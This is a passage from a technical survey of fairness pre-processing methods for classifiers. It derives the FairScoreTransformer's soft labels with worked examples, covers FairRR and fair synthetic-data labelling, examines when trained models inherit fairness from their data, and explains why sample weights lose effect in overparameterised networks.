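Training makes the recorded labels as likely as possible under this formula. For new applicants, the model simply reports $q(x)$.

The user's target positive rate determines the linking probabilities. In the file of job applicants, the employer accepted 40% of the women and 80% of the men. Suppose the target is 60% for both. For women, the method assumes that every acceptance was right and some rejections were wrong, so a woman with $\bar y=1$ has a $0.4/0.6=2/3$ chance of a recorded acceptance, and a woman with $\bar y=0$ has no chance of one. For men, it assumes that every rejection was right and some acceptances were wrong, so a man with $\bar y=1$ was certainly accepted, and a man with $\bar y=0$ had a $1/2$ chance of being accepted.

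These assumptions amount to a soft label. If the model gives a rejected woman $q=0.6$, Bayes' rule puts the chance that her target label is 1 at

$$\frac{0.6\times 1/3}{0.6\times 1/3 + 0.4} = \frac13$$

For a rejected woman with $q=0.2$, it is only about 8%. Massaging would either flip one of these labels completely or leave it unchanged. But the implied soft labels shift as the model learns, so they exist only during training and a data owner cannot publish them. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore say that their method acts during the learning phase. The method also assumes that, within a group, the bias was equally likely to affect anyone with the same target label, whatever their features.

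### The optimisation problem

The FairScoreTransformer calculates its soft labels once, before the modeller trains anything. Suppose for now that the data owner knows the original score $r(x)$ exactly. Wei and colleagues look for the transformed score $r'(x)$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(r(X),r'(X))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-r(X)\log r'(X)-(1-r(X))\log(1-r'(X))\big]$$

This is the log loss that $r'$ would have if the bank used it to predict the original outcomes. With no constraint, the best choice is $r'=r$.

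The same objective also measures how much the dataset changes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, equals this log loss minus a constant when the original distribution comes first and the transformed one second. Jiang and Nachum (2019) used the reverse order in a similar problem and got a different formula. Wei and colleagues justify their order by its link to log loss, which people already use to train and evaluate classifiers.

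The fairness constraints may be any linear inequalities in average scores:

$$\sum_{j} b_{lj}\,\mathbb{E}[r'(X)\mid \mathcal{E}_{lj}] \le c_l, \qquad l=1,\dots,L$$

Each $\mathcal{E}_{lj}$ is an event such as "belongs to group 1" or "belongs to group 1 and repaid", and the numbers $b_{lj}$ and $c_l$ define the constraint. Mean score parity with a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ becomes

$$-\varepsilon \le \mathbb{E}[r'(X)\mid A=a]-\mathbb{E}[r'(X)] \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every group } a$$

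This compares each group with the whole population, so two groups of equal size may differ by up to $2\varepsilon$. For the score version of equalized odds, the data owner makes the same comparison separately among repayers and among defaulters. A limit on the ratio between a group's average and the overall average also fits the general form. Demographic parity at a threshold does not fit, because a decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and so is not linear in the score. Calibration within groups does not fit either, and Wei and colleagues leave it for future work.

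### Deriving the formula for the new score

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a price $\lambda_l\ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to charge for violations. This leads to the Lagrangian, which the scores should make as large as possible:

$$L(r',\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}\big[H(r(X),r'(X))\big] - \sum_l\lambda_l\sum_j b_{lj}\,\mathbb{E}[r'(X)\mid\mathcal{E}_{lj}] + \sum_l c_l\lambda_l$$

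The averages over different events make this look complicated, but each of them can be written as an average over everybody:

$$\mathbb{E}[r'(X)\mid\mathcal{E}] = \mathbb{E}\left[r'(X)\,\frac{\Pr(\mathcal{E}\mid X)}{\Pr(\mathcal{E})}\right]$$

All the charges then combine into a single term, $-\mathbb{E}[\mu(X)\,r'(X)]$, with

$$\mu(x)=\sum_l\lambda_l\sum_j b_{lj}\,v_{lj}(x)$$

where $v_{lj}(x)$ is the ratio of probabilities from the previous formula, calculated for the event $\mathcal{E}_{lj}$ and a person with features $x$.

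$\mu(x)$ is the penalty per unit of score for a person with features $x$. A positive $\mu(x)$ lowers the score and a negative one raises it.

Once the prices are fixed, the Lagrangian is an average of separate terms, one for each $x$, and the best $r'(x)$ for one person does not depend on anyone else's. Setting the derivative with respect to $r'(x)$ to zero gives

$$\frac{r}{r'}-\frac{1-r}{1-r'}=\mu$$

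Multiplying by $r'(1-r')$ turns this into $r-r'=\mu\,r'(1-r')$, which is the quadratic equation $\mu r'^2-(1+\mu)r'+r=0$. Only one of its roots always lies between 0 and 1:

$$r'(x)=\frac{1+\mu(x)-\sqrt{(1+\mu(x))^2-4\,r(x)\,\mu(x)}}{2\mu(x)}$$

If $\mu(x)=0$, then $r'(x)=r(x)$. This is equation 9 of Wei and colleagues, and it gives the following soft labels:

| Original score | $\mu=-1$ | $\mu=-0.5$ | $\mu=0.5$ | $\mu=1$ |
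|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.171 | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| 0.3 | 0.548 | 0.422 | 0.215 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.293 |
| 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.785 | 0.578 | 0.452 |
| 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.932 | 0.829 | 0.684 |

The equation $r-r'=\mu\,r'(1-r')$ explains the pattern. The change is largest when the new score is near 1/2 and small when it is near 0 or 1, where log loss penalizes errors most. The transformation also preserves the order of scores among people with the same $\mu$.

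### Finding the multipliers

The formula leaves only the prices to determine. Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the *dual problem*, in which the scores no longer appear as unknowns. Define

$$g(\mu;r) = -H(r,r')-\mu r'$$

where $r'$ comes from the formula. For mean score parity, the dual problem is

$$\min_\lambda\; \mathbb{E}\big[g(\mu(X);r(X))\big]+\varepsilon\sum_a|\lambda_a|, \qquad \mu(x)=\sum_a\lambda_a\left(\frac{\Pr(A=a\mid X=x)}{\Pr(A=a)}-1\right)$$

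Each group has two Lagrange multipliers, one for the upper limit and one for the lower limit. When $\varepsilon$ is positive, a group cannot be at both limits at once, so a single number $\lambda_a$ of either sign can replace the pair. With two groups, there are therefore only two unknowns, even in a dataset of a million people. Equalized odds needs two unknowns per group. The problem is also convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

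The derivative of the first term with respect to $\lambda_a$ shows why the solution is fair. It equals $-(\mathbb{E}[r'\mid A=a]-\mathbb{E}[r'])$, the negative of the group's gap. If $\varepsilon=0$, every gap is zero at the minimum. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, $\lambda_a$ can be nonzero only if the group's gap is exactly $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$.

When the protected attribute is one of the features, $\Pr(A=a\mid X=x)$ is 1 for the person's own group and 0 for the others. Everyone in group $a$ then has the same multiplier:

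$$\mu_a=\frac{\lambda_a}{\Pr(A=a)}-\sum_b\lambda_b$$

These multipliers average to zero over the population. If two groups make up 10% and 90% of applicants, the smaller group's multiplier is therefore nine times as large as the other group's and has the opposite sign. Changing the smaller group's average affects fewer people, so the total loss is lower if that group's average changes more.

### An example with exact parity

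For example, a dataset might have two groups of equal size. In group 1, half the people have an original score of 0.9 and half have 0.5. In group 0, half have 0.5 and half have 0.1. The average is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0, and the data owner wants the averages to be exactly equal. The model is allowed to use group membership.

Because the groups are equally large, their multipliers are equal and opposite. The solution is $\mu_1=20/21$ and $\mu_0=-20/21$. For the score of 0.9 in group 1, $(1+\mu)^2$ is $1681/441$ and $4r\mu$ is $1512/441$, so the square root is $13/21$ and

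$$r'=\frac{41/21-13/21}{40/21}=\frac{28}{40}=0.7$$

The same calculation turns 0.5 into 0.3 in group 1. In group 0, 0.5 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.3. All four cases satisfy the condition from the derivation:

| Group | $r$ | $r'$ | $r/r'-(1-r)/(1-r')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | $9/7-1/3=20/21$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | $5/3-5/7=20/21$ |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | $5/7-5/3=-20/21$ |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | $1/3-9/7=-20/21$ |

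Both groups now average 0.5. Since the objective is convex and the constraint is linear, scores that satisfy both this condition and the constraint are the best possible. The log loss against the original outcomes rises from 0.509 to 0.611. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would also achieve parity, but it would raise the loss to 0.693.

Every score moves by 0.2 only because 0.7 and 0.3 are equally far from 1/2. In general, the formula does not shift every score in a group by the same amount. The two groups also end up with identical distributions of scores, so they have equal approval rates at every threshold. Equal mean scores alone would not guarantee this. The new scores no longer match repayment rates. People with a soft label of 0.7 repay 90% of the time in group 1 and 50% of the time in group 0.

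The order of the distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence affects the solution. If the transformed distribution comes first, the same derivation adds the same constant to the log-odds, $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, of everyone in a group. In the example, exact parity then requires scores of 0.75 and 0.25 in both groups. These scores are a little further apart, but their log loss against the original outcomes is slightly higher, at 0.617.

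To hand over the result, the data owner includes each person twice. With one person at each original score in each group, the complete training file is:

| Group | Original score (not in the file) | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

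In each group, the rows with label 1 have a total weight of 1 out of 2. The file does not show who repaid. The recorded outcomes helped to estimate $r(x)$, but two people with identical features get identical rows even if one repaid and the other defaulted. Massaging and reweighing treat those two people differently.

### When the model may not use the group

If the protected attribute is not among the features, the formula for $\mu(x)$ still works, but the data owner has to estimate $\Pr(A=a\mid X=x)$. They can do this by training any classifier that outputs probabilities on the group memberships in the training file. If a person's features give no information about their group, then $\Pr(A=a\mid X=x)=\Pr(A=a)$, so $\mu(x)=0$ and their score stays the same. The more strongly the features indicate one group, the closer $\mu(x)$ is to that group's multiplier.

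Under this restriction, exact parity can remove all the information in the scores. Suppose that the example has a single feature with three values, high, middle and low, which correspond to the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Only group 1 has the high value and only group 0 has the low one, while half of each group has the middle value. For the middle value, $\mu=0$ and the score remains 0.5. The groups' average scores can therefore be equal only if the high and low scores are equal. The best solution, with $\mu=1.6$ for the high value and $-1.6$ for the low one, gives everybody a score of 0.5, whereas a model that could use the group kept a difference between 0.7 and 0.3.

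For equalized odds, the multiplier depends on the outcome too:

$$\mu(x)=\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\frac{\Pr(Y=y\mid X=x)}{\Pr(Y=y)}\sum_a\lambda_{a,y}\left(\frac{\Pr(A=a\mid X=x,Y=y)}{\Pr(A=a\mid Y=y)}-1\right)$$

The constraint compares repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters, but nobody knows in advance whether a new applicant will repay. The formula therefore weights the two sets of Lagrange multipliers by the applicant's probability of repaying. If $A$ is not among the features, the second classifier has to predict the group from both the features and the outcome.

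### Why changing the features does not help

Calmon and colleagues changed both the features and the labels, but under the FairScoreTransformer's objective, nothing is lost by leaving the features alone. Suppose a data owner replaces features $x$ with $x'=h(x)$ and assigns a score $s(x')$ to the result. Each person then receives the score $s(h(x))$, which is just another function of $x$, and the optimisation already covers all such functions. Choosing the replacement at random would not help either. Averaging the random scores for each $x$ would keep the same group means, and because log loss is convex, the loss would be no higher.

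The argument depends on measuring both usefulness and fairness from the scores alone. It does not apply if the data owner wants to hide the protected attribute from someone who inspects the features. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly say that a fair classifier needs only fair labels, but that someone who wants to sell the data may need fair features too.

Changing features also makes a model harder to use. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) train a neural network that alters the features and, optionally, the labels. Anyone who uses a model trained on the altered data must convert each new applicant's features in the same way, and Sohn, Lin and Song acknowledge that this is awkward for users without access to the conversion. With the FairScoreTransformer, new applicants' features go into the model unchanged.

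### Running the method on real data

A real data owner does not know $r(x)$ and has only a file of $n$ people. The procedure of Wei and colleagues then has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to estimate $r(x)$. If the protected attribute is not a feature, train another to predict the group.
2. Find the multipliers $\lambda$ by solving the dual problem, with averages over the file in place of expectations.
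3. Calculate $\mu(x_i)$ and then $r'(x_i)$ for each person.
4. Write out the two weighted rows for each person and pass the file to the modeller.

If the modeller needs yes-or-no predictions, they then have to apply a threshold. Wei and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on the training set.

For the second step they use the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which splits a large optimisation into easy pieces. It temporarily gives every person their own $\mu_i$, without requiring that it agree with the shared $\lambda$, and repeats three updates:

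- For each person separately, choose the $\mu_i$ that makes the person's term in the dual objective small and stays close to the value that the current $\lambda$ implies. This is a search over one number, and a computer can do it for everyone in parallel.
- Choose the $\lambda$ that best fits all the $\mu_i$, with the penalty $\varepsilon\sum_a|\lambda_a|$. This is a small quadratic problem with one or two unknowns per group.
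- Add the remaining disagreement between each $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ to a running total for that person, so that a persistent disagreement carries more weight in the next round.

The computation per round grows linearly with the number of people. The derivatives in the first update have explicit formulas, and the matrix in the second is the same every round.

Wei and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated first model can produce scores that miss the fairness target. The severity depends on the constraint. For mean score parity with the group as a feature, the dual problem equalises the actual averages of the soft labels in the file even if the estimates of $r(x)$ are poor, but the labels will then be further from the real repayment rates than necessary. Equalized odds is more vulnerable because the method uses the estimated $r(x)$ to calculate the average scores of repayers and defaulters.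 If the data owner must infer the group, errors in that estimate can also leave a gap between the true groups.

### What the consistency theorem proves

With more data, the multipliers should approach the ones that an owner with perfect knowledge would choose. A version of the paper titled *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* proves a result of this kind. Write $J(\lambda)$ for the dual objective in the whole population, $\lambda^*$ for its minimiser, and $\hat\lambda$ for the multipliers calculated from a file of $n$ people. Theorem 1 states that

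$$J(\hat\lambda)\to J(\lambda^*)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

It assumes that the protected attribute is available when the model makes predictions, that $\varepsilon$ is greater than zero, and that the estimated scores converge to the true ones. Each group must also make up at least a fixed minimum share of the population. For equalized odds, each combination of group and outcome must meet this minimum.

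The proof first shows that the multipliers cannot be arbitrarily large. Giving everyone the same score satisfies any of these parity constraints, and the best such score has a log loss of at most $\log 2$. It follows that the optimal multipliers satisfy

$$\sum_a|\lambda_a|\le\frac{\log 2}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the limit is about 13.9. Within this bounded region, the dual objective calculated from the data converges uniformly to the population objective. The two differ because the sample is finite and the group shares and scores are estimated, but Wei and colleagues show that the error from each of these three sources shrinks to zero. The multipliers that minimise the objective on the data must therefore be nearly optimal for the population.

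The bound grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so the theorem does not cover exact parity. The example with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 therefore falls outside it, but that solution is correct because it satisfies the conditions directly. The theorem also concerns the value of the dual objective and gives no rate at which the error shrinks, so a data owner with 5,000 records cannot use it to calculate how far the soft labels may miss the fairness target. It also does not cover the modeller's classifier, which has these properties only if it reproduces $r'(x)$.

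### Flipping labels at random

A data owner can use the probabilities to draw new hard labels instead of publishing the probabilities themselves. *Randomised response* is an old survey technique for sensitive questions. Respondents sometimes give the opposite of their true answer by chance, so no single answer reveals much. *FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) applies this idea to fairness by flipping positive labels in the favoured group and negative labels in the disadvantaged group, with probabilities calculated in advance.

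FairRR calculates its flipping probabilities from the same group thresholds $H_1(t)$ and $H_0(t)$ as Fair Up- and Down-Sampling, with group 1 as the favoured group. It keeps a positive label in group 1 with probability $1/(2H_1)$. A person whose chance of a positive label was $\eta$ now has a chance of $\eta/(2H_1)$, which is above 1/2 exactly when $\eta>H_1$. In group 0, FairRR keeps a negative label with probability $1/(2-2H_0)$, which moves the threshold to $H_0$ in the same way. FairRR uses the flipping probabilities that change the fewest labels among all those that produce these thresholds. It finds $t$ by bisection, as Fair Up- and Down-Sampling does.

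FairRR and the FairScoreTransformer can produce quite different labels, because FairRR targets decisions and the FairScoreTransformer targets average scores. In the example with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, let $t=0.05$, so that FairRR flips about 9% of the eligible labels. The chances of a positive label become 0.82 and 0.45 in group 1, and 0.55 and 0.18 in group 0. A threshold of 1/2 now selects half of each group, so demographic parity holds. However, the average scores are 0.64 and 0.36, so most of the original gap remains. A bank that only makes yes-or-no decisions would need far smaller changes to its data than one that uses the scores themselves, for example to set interest rates.

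Zeng, Ward and Cheng tested FairRR with logistic regression on 100 random splits of three datasets, aiming for no gap at all in positive decisions:

| Dataset | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, FairRR | Gap, original labels | Gap, FairRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 84.1% | 82.0% | 18.8 points | 0.7 points |
| COMPAS | 67.6% | 66.0% | 28.3 points | 2.7 points |
| Law school admissions | 78.7% | 78.5% | 6.0 points | 0.6 points |

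On the census data, resampling until label and group were independent left a gap of 9.1 points, although accuracy was higher, at 83.6%. FairRR could also be tuned to a chosen gap. Targets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 points on the same data gave average gaps of 4.0, 8.1, 12.1 and 16.1. The random flips added little instability in these tests. The standard deviation of the gap across splits was 0.5 points on the census data, but 1.9 on COMPAS.

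The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes and two groups. Sohn and colleagues tested it on census data with five kinds of model and found that it worked well with boosted trees and with a linear model that uses kernels, but failed clearly with nearest neighbours. A nearest-neighbour vote depends on a handful of labels, so a few random flips can change it. To avoid this noise, a data owner could set every positive label in the favoured group to a soft value of 0.91 instead of flipping 9% of them.

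### Labelling synthetic people

Researchers who simulate epidemics use synthetic populations, which are artificial datasets that resemble a country's inhabitants but often lack health information. In *An Optimization-Based Algorithm for Fair and Calibrated Synthetic Data Generation*, Burgard, Pamplona and Pinheiro (2025) add health information to a synthetic German population of about 85 million. They train a random forest on a health survey with some 20,000 respondents, use it to estimate each synthetic person's probability of having a condition such as diabetes, and then convert the probabilities into hard labels.

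The conversion is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let $z_{ik}$ be 1 if person $i$ receives label $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_{ik}$ be the estimated probability of that label. The program maximises the average probability of the assigned labels, with a penalty whenever the number of people in a group with a given label differs from a target count. Integer programs of this size are normally too hard to solve, but Burgard and colleagues prove that this one has at least one best solution in whole numbers even without the whole-number requirement, because its constraints have a structure called total unimodularity. They can therefore drop the requirement and solve an ordinary linear program for each German state.

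A test of the method used the survey itself, with 5% of the labels for training and two groups: people under 60 and people 60 or over. The method's counts nearly always matched the targets exactly. A majority vote of the forest's trees missed the targets, especially among older people, and had a lower F1 score in both groups. The F1 score combines the share of real cases found with the share of predicted cases that are real.

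"Fair" here means that each group keeps its own rate, unlike in demographic parity, where all groups have the same rate. In the synthetic German population, 22.6% of younger and 55.7% of older people have high blood pressure, almost exactly as in the survey. If a data owner entered the same target rate for every group, the program would act much like massaging, because with two labels it gives the positive label to the people in each group with the highest probabilities. *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) also combines an ensemble of models with a calibrated linear program.

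*Strong Statistical Parity Through Fair Synthetic Data* aims to treat groups equally. Its generator, a model that produces artificial records, learns a probability of the positive outcome for each record. The method makes the whole distribution of these probabilities the same in every group, either while it generates the records or in a later step. A model trained on the result should then predict the positive outcome at the same rate in every group, at any threshold, even for people in the original, biased data.

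Equal distributions are also possible without synthetic records. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Zehlike and colleagues (2020) that moves each group's scores towards a common distribution between those of the groups. In the example with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the halfway distribution averages the two groups' higher scores (0.9 and 0.5) to 0.7 and their lower scores (0.5 and 0.1) to 0.3. The FairScoreTransformer produces the same soft labels. With less symmetrical scores, the two methods would usually produce different labels, because matching entire distributions requires larger changes than matching averages.

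## When does an ordinary learner inherit the fairness of its training data?

The argument for fair soft labels is that a well-fitted model reproduces the transformed score $r'(x)$, which is fair, so the model is fair too, even if the modeller never thought about fairness.

Wei and colleagues formally assume the first step, that the modeller's classifier approximates $r'(x)$, or a thresholded version of it if the classifier only outputs yes or no. They think any modeller doing the job properly will meet this condition, because $r'(x)$ is the best possible prediction of the new labels. Careless or malicious modellers may not meet it, and a competent, well-meaning one can also break it, for example by deleting the column for sex. Even a perfect copy of $r'(x)$ can treat groups unequally if the owner calculated the scores from bad estimates, the population has changed, or the bank turns the scores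 into decisions.

### How good does the fit have to be?

No model copies $r'(x)$ exactly. Write $q(x)$ for the model's prediction, $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the two groups' shares of the population, and $G$ for the gap between the groups' average scores. Let $D$ be the excess loss, which is the model's average log loss on the new labels minus the lowest possible value. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the excess loss for one person is at least $2(q-r')^2$. Averaging over the two groups then gives

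$$|G(q)-G(r')|\le\sqrt{\frac{D}{2\,p_0\,p_1}}$$

In the example with original scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the lowest possible loss on the new labels is 0.611. A model with a loss of 0.616, only 0.005 higher, could still have a gap as large as 10 percentage points between two groups of equal size. If one group made up only 10% of the population, the same excess loss would allow a gap of 17 points. These are worst cases, in which the model's predictions are too high for everyone in one group and too low for everyone in the other. Errors in opposite directions within a group cancel out. The modeller can check the fit by using the weights in the file to recover the soft labels and calculate the lowest possible loss.

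Some models get the averages right even when they fit badly. Take logistic regression without regularisation, with an intercept and with group membership among its features. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to the group's coefficient is zero, which means that

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }1}\big(q(x_i)-r'(x_i)\big)=0$$

Together with the intercept, this implies the same equation for group 0, so each group's average prediction in the training data equals its average soft label, however crudely the model handles income or debts. The argument fails for equalized odds, because the model has no coefficient for the outcome. It also fails if the model is not allowed to use group membership.

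### Models that are too simple

Suppose the group is not a feature, and the only feature has the values low, middle and high, with soft labels of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Everyone in group 1 has the middle value. Half of group 0 has the low value and half has the high one. The average soft label is 0.5 in both groups, so the labels satisfy mean score parity.

If the modeller codes the three values as 0, 1 and 2, logistic regression fits these labels perfectly. A decision tree with a single split cannot, because it has to give two of the three values the same score. If the groups are the same size and the tree merges low with middle, it gives both values a score of 0.367. Group 1 then averages 0.367 and group 0 averages 0.633. Merging middle with high fits equally well and reverses the gap. The same fair training data can therefore lead to a gap of 27 points in either direction, depending on how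 the program breaks the tie between these two splits.

Real models are less crude, but they can still have this problem. Wei and colleagues say imperfect fit is the likely reason their soft labels sometimes did less well with boosted trees.

### Dropped features and regularisation

A modeller might remove the protected attribute in order to be fair, or because the law seems to require it. If the data owner assumed that the model would use the group, this brings part of the disparity back. In the example with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, there are again three feature values, and only the middle one occurs in both groups:

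| | Group 1, high | Group 1, middle | Group 0, middle | Group 0, low | Gap in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Soft label | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model without the group | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For people with the middle value, the model trained without the group feature learns the average of 0.3 and 0.7, which restores half of the original gap. To avoid this, the data owner must know which features the modeller will use and calculate the soft labels for those features.

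A program that screens features one at a time would also discard the group-membership column, without anyone deciding to remove it. The soft labels have the same average in both groups, so group membership helps predict them only in combination with the other feature.

Regularisation, which penalises large coefficients to prevent overfitting, has a milder version of the same effect. With a lasso penalty of $\lambda$ on the size of each coefficient, logistic regression no longer has to match the soft labels' gap exactly. If the model codes the group as 0 or 1 and does not penalise the intercept, its gap in the training data can differ from the soft labels' gap by up to $\lambda/(p_0p_1)$. This is $4\lambda$ for two equal groups and about $11\lambda$ when one group is 10% of the data. Very strong regularisation would close the gap again by giving everybody nearly the same score, but the model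 would be useless.

### Learners that take no weights or soft labels

The usual file contains each person twice, with opposite labels and different weights. A program that ignores the weights trains on one positive and one negative example of each person, so it predicts a 50% chance for every applicant, whatever their features. These predictions show no disparity but are useless, which the modeller should notice.

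Sohn and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbour methods cannot use instance weights without substantial changes. One workaround is to replace the weights with copies, so that a person with a soft label of 0.7 appears ten times, seven with label 1 and three with label 0. The number of neighbours has to grow in proportion, or the vote will consist only of copies of one person. Drawing a single random hard label for each person would be simpler, but nearest-neighbour methods perform badly with such noise, as the results with FairRR showed.

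### Labels that miss their own target

If the owner's estimate of the original score is poor, a modeller who reproduces the soft labels perfectly will reproduce the owner's mistake as well. Equalized odds is the constraint most at risk. Suppose half of a group has a soft label of 0.8 and half has 0.4, and the owner believes that these people repay with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The average soft label among repayers should then be

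$$\frac{0.8\times0.8+0.4\times0.4}{0.8+0.4}=0.667$$

If everyone in the group actually repays with probability 0.6, the true average among repayers is 0.6. The owner has then matched the other group to the wrong number, and the modeller cannot detect this from the file.

A change in the population has a similar effect. Wei and colleagues warn that their transformation, like most pre-processing and post-processing, is vulnerable to differences between the training data and the people the bank later applies the model to. In the example with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the people in group 0 have soft labels of 0.7 and 0.3 in equal numbers. Suppose that a few years later, 80% of group 0's applicants are the kind who score 0.7. Group 0 now averages 0.62, while group 1, if it has not changed, still averages 0.5. The model gives each kind of applicant the same score as before, but it now favours group 0 by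 12 points.

### Choosing a model on the original outcomes

The transformed file doesn't show who repaid, but a modeller at the same bank may have the original outcomes, or may collect new ones after lending to some customers. The modeller would naturally test models on these outcomes, which can lead them to choose a less fair model.

Suppose that the modeller has trained two models on the soft labels from the example, one with the group as a feature and one without it:

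| | Log loss on the new labels | Log loss on the original outcomes | Gap in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the group | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Without the group | 0.652 | 0.567 | 0.2 |

The model that uses the group as an input scores better on the new labels, but the model without it scores better on the original outcomes, because its errors in fitting the soft labels move its predictions back towards the original scores. Using the original outcomes to set the strength of regularisation or decide when to stop training can have the same effect, and using them to recalibrate the scores can undo the transformation directly. A data owner who wants to keep the fairness of the labels should therefore ask the modeller to use the new labels for validation as well as training.

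### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Suppose now that everything has gone well and the model reproduces $r'(x)$ perfectly. If the owner equalised average scores and the bank uses a threshold, the approval rates may still differ. The transformation can even create a difference that was not there before. Take two groups of equal size, each consisting of two equally common kinds of applicant. With multipliers of $\mu=0.4$ for group 1 and $-0.4$ for group 0, the FairScoreTransformer's formula gives:

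| Group | Original score | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.441 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.616 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.10 |

The original average scores are 0.495 and 0.34, a gap of 0.155, and both new averages are 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank would have approved half of each group using the original scores. Using the new scores, it approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1, which creates a gap of 50 percentage points in approval rates.

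As in the earlier case of 80% against 20%, equal averages have not produced equal decisions. Wei and colleagues list the effect of thresholding as one of their method's limitations. Their rule of choosing the most accurate threshold would give 0.4 in this example, and the bank would approve half of each group. That threshold works only because it reproduces the original decisions, which were equal. If the original decisions were unequal, the same rule could bring the disparity back.

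Decisions are also more sensitive to a poor fit. An error of 0.02 in everyone's score changes a group's average by at most 0.02, but it can reverse the decision for everyone within 0.02 of the threshold. An owner who knows the bank will make only yes-or-no decisions is better off with a method that targets decisions, such as FairRR.

### Why sample weights can lose their effect in large neural networks

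Reweighing works when a model must make some errors on its training data. A small model cannot fit every row, so the weights determine which errors it makes. Many neural networks are *overparameterised*, which means they have more than enough adjustable parameters to fit every row, so they may make no training errors for the weights to influence.

Consider a person whose features $x$ appear only once in the data, with label 1 and weight $w$. Let $z$ be the log-odds that the network gives this person, so that its prediction is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss on the row and its derivative are

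$$\ell(z)=w\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad \ell'(z)=-\frac{w}{1+e^{z}}$$

The derivative is negative for every finite $z$, so the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, whether $w$ is 0.1 or 100. A larger weight makes the loss steeper but doesn't move its minimum, which is at infinite $z$.

This leaves open what the network predicts for people between the training examples. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) starts from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear models trained on data that a straight boundary can separate. If such a model trains on log loss for long enough, its boundary approaches the one with the greatest distance to the nearest points on either side. That boundary depends on where the points are and is the same for any positive weights.

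Byrd and Lipton tested whether real networks behave this way. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other, and trained nine networks with each for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. By the end, the weighting had no clear relationship to that number. They then combined the nine networks for each weighting by majority vote, and on average 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Among networks with the same weighting but different random starting points, agreement was 78%.

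When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, the sample weights still made little difference, because each image still had only one label and the network could memorise it. An L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Leaving out some of the examples from one class clearly changed the predictions.

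The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while users of BERT typically stop after three or four. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the weights had an effect early in training on CIFAR-10, and that an L2 penalty restored some of it.

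Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a broader result that also covers methods that change the weights during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. For example, in a linear model with squared error and more parameters than rows, each training step adds some multiple of each row's features to the parameters. The weights change these multiples, but not the directions in which the parameters can move. If the rows are linearly independent, only one point that training can reach fits all the labels, so weighted and unweighted training both end there if they reach zero error. For neural networks, the difference between the two resulting models shrinks to zero as the width grows.

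Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They compared unweighted training, fixed weights, and a method that keeps increasing the weight of the group with the higher loss. All three ended with the same parameters, even with a weak L2 penalty. A penalty 100 times as strong made the parameters differ, but the model then no longer fitted the training data. They prove that in wide networks, the weights make little difference unless regularisation is strong enough to worsen the training fit substantially.

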